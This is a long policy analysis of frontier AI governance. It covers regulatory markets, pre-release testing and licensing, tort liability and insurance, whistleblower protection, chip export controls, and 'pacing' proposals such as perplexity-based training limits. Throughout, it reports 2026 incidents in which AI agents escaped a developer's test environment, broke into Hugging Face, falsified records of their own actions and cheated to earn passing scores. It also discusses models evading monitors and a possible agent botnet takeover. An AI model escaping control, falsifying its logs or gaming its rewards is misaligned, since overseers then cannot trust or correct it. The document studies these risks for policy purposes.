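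If developers could choose their regulator, they might choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. An AI developer would have a similar incentive. If a month's delay costs it $50 million, a regulator that finishes a month sooner would save it far more than any likely difference in fees.

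Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on the government to catch lenient regulators, but leniency is difficult to detect when the harm is rare. Suppose the government allows each developer a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator lets the risk rise to 1 in 100. If five developers use this regulator for five years, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.99^25, or about 78%. The regulator would probably have a perfect record despite allowing ten times the permitted risk. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

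Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. Random assignment was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. It would also end the competition for customers that regulatory markets depend on. Evaluators could still compete for good government ratings, which is a better incentive.

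### Would the rules shut out rivals?

Trump's adviser David Sacks has called Amodei's plans "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that serve the company instead of the public. He argues that large laboratories can easily absorb the fixed costs of testing but smaller competitors cannot. He also predicts that the plans would create long queues for approval, like those at the state offices that issue driving licences, and put the US at a disadvantage to China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

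Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, with exemptions based on revenue or spending. This answers Sacks's complaint about the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves, since most developers of such models would be far below the thresholds in Anthropic's framework.

This answer is weaker for a company just large enough to be covered. If compliance cost every covered company $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.03% for Anthropic, whose sales in August were running at $65 billion a year. Congress could reduce this burden by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by paying for the tests itself.

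Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that neglected some public goals. Fifteen of them mentioned the industry's power to set the agenda. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, but the high bar in Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's refusal to give CAISI a veto fit the experts' concern better than Sacks's.

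Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but frontier AI, unlike restaurants, requires billions of dollars in computing power, so it would have few competitors even without a regulator.

### Tests and testers that do not yet exist

In June, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line and found that the most important requirements rely on tests nobody has developed yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself. Writing the legal definitions may also take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

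An imperfect test can still be useful, but it can miss dangerous models and flag safe ones. For example, a test might catch four out of five dangerous models but wrongly flag one safe model in ten. If five of 100 new models were dangerous, an authority that relied on this test would block four of them, along with nine or ten safe models, and let one dangerous model through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do and how quickly developers can clear up a false alarm.

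Qualified testers are also scarce. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors and help fund new ones. The institute points out that governments usually hire private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check, but America has only about five frontier laboratories. Government assessors might be quicker to set up and would not depend on the companies for income. ARI also wants the government to do the first assessments, and to hand some work to private assessors only if a healthy market for them develops. Both proposals are sensible, although the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

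Whoever designs the tests will strongly influence what the law means in practice. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements together with the companies. The institute warns that if a neutral law relies on the industry's benchmarks, the industry will in effect regulate itself. It recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

### Models that never reach the public

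A check before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were still being tested. Whether a law covers such cases depends on its definitions. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill text published by Representative Lori Trahan, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Any duty that began at deployment would not apply to a model used only by the developer's staff and agents, so lawmakers would need a separate rule for internal use.

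The risk reports in Anthropic's June proposal would cover the riskier internal models, and OpenAI's June proposal calls for certified assessors to examine internal deployments periodically. Both would give the government more information than it has now, but neither would require approval before a company starts using a new model internally, when its staff know least about how the model behaves.

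### Which designs would slow development

The table applies the five tests to three designs. Regulatory markets could provide the testing in the second or third.

| Test | Tests without a veto (OpenAI) | Power to block releases (Anthropic) | Licence before training (Bengio and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require something new? | Little for companies that already let CAISI test their models | Outside review, and a duty to fix serious risks | A safety case that the authority accepts |
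| Which stages does it cover? | Release, with periodic checks on internal use | Release, with reports on riskier internal models | Training and everything after it |
| Can anyone detect a breach? | Easily | Yes, if evaluators are competent and independent | Only with inspectors or monitoring of data centres |
| What follows a breach? | Penalties for skipping a test, but only criticism for ignoring its findings | Fines and blocked releases | The authority stops the training run |
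| Does it survive competition? | Yes, it takes little time | Yes among American rivals | Less well if foreign developers continue |

OpenAI's design would mainly steer development. CAISI's tests have already led to quick repairs, and a duty to publish the findings would make companies less willing to ignore them. Anthropic's design would also steer the development of most models and slow only those that failed.

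A fixed review of 45 days would set the public frontier back only once, by about 1.7 points on the Epoch index. A shortage of reviewers would have a much larger effect. Suppose five developers each release four new models a year, and the authority has one team that needs 45 days per model. The team can review only eight of the 20 models a year, so the queue grows by 12 every year. Three teams could review 24, so no lasting queue would form.

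OpenAI's proposed deadline would avoid a queue, but it would also let companies release untested models when CAISI is busiest. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead. That seems a fair compromise, provided Congress also funds enough reviewers.

Only a licence required before training would directly slow the development of models that companies use internally. It would also be the hardest kind to design, because the developer would have to argue that a model is safe before it exists. An authority could license training in stages and require tests at each stage before the developer continues. If no developer could make a convincing safety case, the licence requirement would amount to a ban until the science improved. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be able to block the development of models whose dangers nobody can yet control.

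## Proposals built on liability, insider reporting and resilience

Licensing depends on the regulator being able to tell safe models from dangerous ones. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks that governments cannot yet do this and that even the leading laboratories don't know how to build safe systems. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he proposes making developers pay for the risks they take and letting them work out how to reduce those risks. Other proposals rely on employees reporting dangers, or on making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

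### Negligence and strict liability

In most lawsuits over accidents, the victim must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm. American courts apply strict liability to activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

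Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does. If no developer monitors its agents during hacking tests, the victim of an escaped agent will struggle to show that one developer was negligent. Under strict liability the victim doesn't have to prove negligence, so each developer has a reason to be more careful than its rivals.

### Why ordinary damages are too small

Neither rule works well when the harm is larger than a company could pay for. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so the harm would be $10 trillion and the expected harm $1 billion. If the developer and its insurers can pay at most $50 billion, the developer's expected cost is only $5 million. A precaution that costs $100 million and halves the risk would save society $500 million but the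 developer only $2.5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a related but smaller accident happens. Courts would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to reflect how much worse the accident could have been. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI agent that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them. Some fall ill and sue. Their injuries are limited, but the developer had released a system that would deceive people, and the developer could not have known that the harm would be so mild.

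If only one kind of smaller accident is connected to the catastrophe, Weil's formula reduces to

punitive damages = expected harm too large to collect ÷ chance of the smaller accident.

Suppose the model in the example also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage. If that accident happens, the developer owes $1 billion ÷ 0.1, or $10 billion, which it can afford. Its expected liability before release is now $1 billion, equal to the expected harm it imposes on everyone else. A precaution that halves both risks cuts this liability by $500 million, so it is well worth spending $100 million on.

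A developer might instead suppress the small accidents and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. Weil acknowledged this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. His formula guards against it up to a point. If the small accident becomes half as likely and the catastrophe does not, the damages double, so the developer's expected payment stays the same. But once the small accident is less likely than 1 in 50, the damages exceed the $50 billion the developer can pay, and making the accident even less likely saves it money. The full formula also puts more weight on accidents whose prevention would reduce the larger risk.

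A jury would have to estimate that larger risk, and experts disagree enormously about it. Putting the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million would justify damages of $100 million instead of $10 billion. Weil replies that juries can be imprecise as long as they are not consistently wrong in one direction. The law is a harder obstacle, because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above single-digit multiples of compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 1,000 times compensation.

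Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main way of governing AI. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. His best argument is that liability makes the companies with the most expertise look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. It could also slow development, since a developer facing a large expected bill might wait for better safety methods. However, he accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that lawsuits work poorly against governments, foreign developers with few local assets, and harms with a long chain of causes, such as election interference.

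### Proving what an agent did

Even under strict liability, a victim must prove which system caused the harm. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. Weil would let victims sue all three if each did something abnormally dangerous. In many states a victim can collect the full damages from one defendant, which then has to recover the others' shares.

When an AI agent acts on its own, the best evidence is usually in the developer's records. Hugging Face noticed the July attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their own actions. Courts could presume that the agent caused the harm if its developer can't produce reliable records. The European Commission proposed a limited presumption of causation for AI cases in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025.

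*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a harsher rule, modelled on the law on chemicals that leak into rivers. A developer would commit an offence if its agents escaped its control and created serious risks, even if it had not been careless. Enforcement would not depend on a victim suing, but developers would have a strong reason not to look for escapes if they faced prosecution for every one.

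Congress has only begun to consider these questions. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong, because a careless developer would pay a higher premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurers have sometimes been effective private regulators, especially for rare disasters. For example, American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect power plants, and sets premiums partly by what they find. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

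Ordinary business policies probably cover most small AI accidents, but they exclude disasters such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout would therefore require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurer it owns, because that insurer would be unlikely to be strict with it. Trout thinks a broader requirement, with about $100 million of cover and many exclusions, would achieve little.

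Insurers willing to sell the cover are hard to find. Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of it at 6–10% of the limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million. Probably no one would sell much more than $500 million. The developers could then form a mutual, an insurer they own together. Each would help pay for the others' accidents, an arrangement similar to the shared liability that made nuclear operators watch one another.

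A mutual would have its own money at stake, unlike a private regulator that a developer hires. But it wouldn't pay for damage above the policy limit, and $2 billion is 0.02% of the harm in the earlier example. Trout answers that precautions against an insurable catastrophe should also reduce the risk of a larger one. That seems likely for better security and monitoring, but less likely if the risk comes from a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to need to.

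Trout and Weil disagree about how much developers should owe. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes capped strict liability, as in nuclear power, so that insurers can cover it. Weil proposes punitive damages to make developers pay for the harms that a cap would exclude.

### What employees know

A victim can sue only after discovering the harm. At least three organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 learned of the break-ins from the agents' developers. A developer's employees may know about a harm much sooner, but developers have sometimes made it financially costly for them to speak out.

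When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal conduct.

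In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and anyone punished for reporting could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offers nearly identical protections and also covers contractors.

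Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's, which protects only warnings about catastrophic risks. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a separate bill in October for people who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. That bill covers far more companies, but Grassley's might be more useful to an employee worried about an experiment that is dangerous but legal.

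Insider reporting matters most for internal deployment, which outsiders cannot see. If a company's summary of the risks is wrong, an employee may be the only person able to tell officials. OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet in late May 2026, about eight weeks before the public learned that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who went to the government in May.

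Legal protection would not have guaranteed a warning, because the employees who traced the June alarm thought the test could safely continue. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch, giving an unrelated reason that she denies. And a report changes what a developer does only if the official who receives it has the power and expertise to act.

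### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Rules about uses fall on the hospitals and banks that apply AI, so they don't address accidents in a developer's own laboratory. Rules about models require a way to identify the dangerous ones in advance. Ball joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan is the law professor who debated liability with Weil.

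Training compute once seemed a good way to do that. Caputo (2025) explains that more pretraining predictably produced more capable models, and only large companies could afford it, so regulators could roughly predict which capabilities were coming and from which companies. Training compute becomes a less reliable guide as progress comes from other methods. A threshold based on a company's revenue or spending avoids this problem, and would also cover an internal agent built from several smaller models.

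A company-wide rule also suits failures that don't come from any one model. When OpenAI let its hacking test continue after the June alarm, the fault lay in how the company passed on information and who had authority to stop the test. A regulator could require better procedures for both. But changing who is covered does not make the duties any stricter.

### Making society harder to damage

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many defences, not just control of the models. They call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. They want to reform institutions as well as protect them. For example, if AI finds new drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would ask how to speed up the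 trials.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against restricting releases. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent and that competitors match the best models within months. A government trying to keep a dangerous ability scarce would have to restrict published weights, then access to models on companies' servers, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers, and a breakthrough in cheap training could still defeat the effort.

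Resilience proposals would focus on protecting the targets of attacks. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals, schools and power grids, and reward people who report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match are a precedent. They were free to everyone, and defenders used them routinely.

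Kapoor and Narayanan understate one bottleneck, which is that few companies can afford the data centres still needed to train a frontier model. But they are right that a delay of a few months helps only if people use it to prepare. They also explain that governments neglect this preparation because it requires legislators, agencies and thousands of organisations to cooperate, while restricting a few AI companies takes only one decision. Several victims of the 2026 break-ins never noticed them, which suggests that much of the preparation remains to be done.

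Some harms, however, may leave nobody able to recover. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt frontier AI development, argue that humanity will already have lost once a hostile superintelligence exists. On that view, better-defended hospitals would not help. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* adds that an alarming accident can be a wasted opportunity if the response goes into resilience instead of prevention.

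*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger, in which companies and governments replace people with AI one job and one decision at a time, until a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little need for its citizens. No single step is a disaster, so there may be no accident to sue over and no emergency for an employee to report. The institutions that would have to make society resilient are among those that stop depending on people.

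### Whether small failures come first

Most of these disagreements depend on whether serious failures will be small and visible before they are large. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, think they will, and call this the continuity hypothesis. They count the 2026 break-ins as evidence for it, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they are run. They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

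Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst failures to come without such warning. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a warning. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every component of the spacecraft, but nobody understands an AI model that well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) point out that agents began escaping inside OpenAI in May, but outsiders didn't learn how serious the events were until August.

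The break-ins show that small failures can come before large ones and that people react to them. They are weaker evidence that later failures will be visible too, because the known cases are the ones somebody noticed. Some of OpenAI's agents had already learned to falsify their records, and more capable agents will probably be better at it. This uncertainty is a particular problem for Weil's proposal, because he concedes that his punitive damages would not work against a catastrophe that is unlikely to give any warning.

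## Limits on the pace of development

Making developers pay for accidents might persuade some of them to slow down, but it leaves the decision to them. A few existing rules and proposals would directly limit the pace of development. The main one in force is the US control on exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which the US government uses to limit China's technological and military power, not to make AI safer.

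### Controls on chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its fastest chips to China without a licence. Nvidia then made a version with slower connections between chips, the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The department restricted the H800 too in October 2023. But in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

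Chinese companies can also rent chips they cannot buy. A developer in Beijing could send its data to a data centre in another country and train a model on Nvidia chips there without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

There is some evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Both companies would benefit from looser controls, so they have a reason to stress the damage. After nearly four years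 of controls, the best Chinese model in the summer of 2026 was only a little over four months behind the best American one, though nobody knows how close it would have been without them.

If Chinese models had been gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch index, as American ones had, and that rate halved because releases came half as often, the American lead would grow from 5 points to 12 within a year, or from about four months of progress to about ten. This estimate is probably too high, because each release might be a bigger step and some Chinese companies depend less on rented chips.

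Even so, the world frontier would be no lower, because American developers set it. It might be slightly higher, since some of the chips that Chinese companies cannot get would go to American ones. But a longer lead would make a deliberate American slowdown more effective. With a lead of four months, a year-long American pause sets the public frontier back by only four or five months. If American developers were instead 12 points ahead of rivals who gain 7 a year, they could pause for a year and still be 5 points ahead.

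This is one reason Amodei wants to keep the export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. However, the controls also push China to develop its own chips, which would eventually leave the US with less influence over Chinese AI. They also don't stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers and so catches up more cheaply. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (quoted in Willison, 2026).

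China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft list of 23 AI technologies that includes some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

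The Chinese draft would affect who gets the technology more than how fast anyone develops it. Nobody can recall the weights that DeepSeek and Moonshot have already published. But even a simple licensing requirement would let officials refuse permission, which could deprive foreign developers of a good free model to build on.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

By 2026 some of the people building frontier models also wanted a way to slow down. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the length of tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes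 80% of its own code*.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Unlike the 2023 pause letter, which demanded that laboratories stop training at once, it does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of pausing rather than an immediate pause.

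SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 867 of them are named and 267 are anonymous. Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which may explain why the request is so mild.

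On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further and argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should already be slowing down. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

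He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

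Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and METR's staff moved in the following month.

Amodei saw little sense in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares using those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on companies using the time for safety research, and on the research making enough progress without better models, which Anthropic doubted in February when it dropped its promise to pause.

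In his November sequel, Amodei listed five elements of a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and host outside evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over its own development completely, and would govern the overall pace of frontier progress. He still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

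### Who would stop, and who would gain

The companies could simply stop, and some have done so briefly. Besides Anthropic's six-week delay, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But a company that stops for long loses customers and investors without holding back the frontier much, because its rivals continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledge this, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the point.

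A joint decision would solve that problem but could violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. An agreement to train weaker models might look like such a restriction. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's help. This gives the companies a good reason to ask for government involvement, but it does not excuse them from the precautions that each can take alone.

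Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting him set the pace. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown could protect its position. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, responds to such suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) by saying that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. That is probably true, but the proposal could still protect the people who made it.

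Whether a limit protects incumbents depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading company is 10 points ahead of its nearest rival and both gain 14 points a year. If a law sets a ceiling at the leader's present level, the rival catches up in less than nine months. If the law instead lets every company gain at most 7 points a year, the leader stays 10 points ahead for as long as the law lasts, and the rival takes twice as long to reach the leader's present level. A ceiling is therefore easier to defend against the charge of protecting incumbents. Amodei's "speed limits" could protect them if they restrict every company's rate of progress equally.

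The hardest objection to answer concerns China. Earlier in 2026 Amodei himself could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop developing such a valuable technology. The United States could slow down briefly without their consent by using up part of its lead, but a long slowdown would require their agreement. Some of the experts Nolan cites suggest an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with limits on both sides and ways to check them. One encouraging feature of that precedent is that the United States and the Soviet Union did not need to trust each other first. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in the Soviet Union, later Russia, while inspectors from the other side did the same in Utah.

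China might also want an agreement for its own reasons, since its official guidance warns that people could lose control of AI. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Officials who use the hotline would learn whether the other side reports honestly, though it would not limit either country's AI development.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

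A limit on capability needs a measure that developers can watch while they train a model. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a text again and again, and each time gives a probability to every possible token. Pretraining loss is low if the tokens that actually come next had high probabilities. For a test text of N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale and equals e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7. On average, the model then predicts as well as if it had to guess among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

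On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using perplexity in shared safety standards. The Rupture Brief explains that OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

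Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He expects the monitors that read a model's written reasoning to become less reliable, and gives a successor to them as an example of a milestone. The passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) gives no value for the first limit.

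A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute, because it would still apply to a company that found a way to train with less compute. Developers can also forecast a model's loss before they finish training it, so they could stop before reaching the limit.

### What a limit on loss would miss

In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's data and released Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out in a table. Some of its figures are below. Each company measures loss on its own code, so losses are comparable among the Claude models and among the OpenAI models, but not between the two groups.

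| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models gained 10 points with hardly any change in loss. Before late 2025, Anthropic's models were improving by about 15.5 points a year on this scale, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, so 10 points was about eight months of progress. The OpenAI figures are stronger evidence against Pachocki's proposal. A 2023 agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

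The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that this might be more dangerous. Models can learn to earn their rewards by cheating, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score.

Comparing models from different companies is a separate, easier problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90, while one that splits it into 180 has a loss per token of 0.65 and wrongly appears far more capable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis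 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a single test for all companies. The third party would have to keep the text secret so that companies couldn't train on it.

Companies could also make a model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, which makes its loss on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would check for such tricks.

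Another weakness is that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a one-year freeze, a company could apply the whole gain at once when the freeze ended, or someone could steal the methods sooner. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because a temporary delay has some value and an imperfect standard can be improved. Their support is reasonable if companies treat the limit as a first step, but much less so if it becomes a substitute for limits on reinforcement learning.

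The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already written that loss does not measure progress outside pretraining, and he too asked for "other measurements". oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. If any one of these measures could trigger a halt, a company could not escape the limit just by shifting effort between stages of training, though the companies would still have to agree on the thresholds.

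### Measuring how much AI builds itself

In September, Anthropic proposed three measures of the pace of development inside a company: how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

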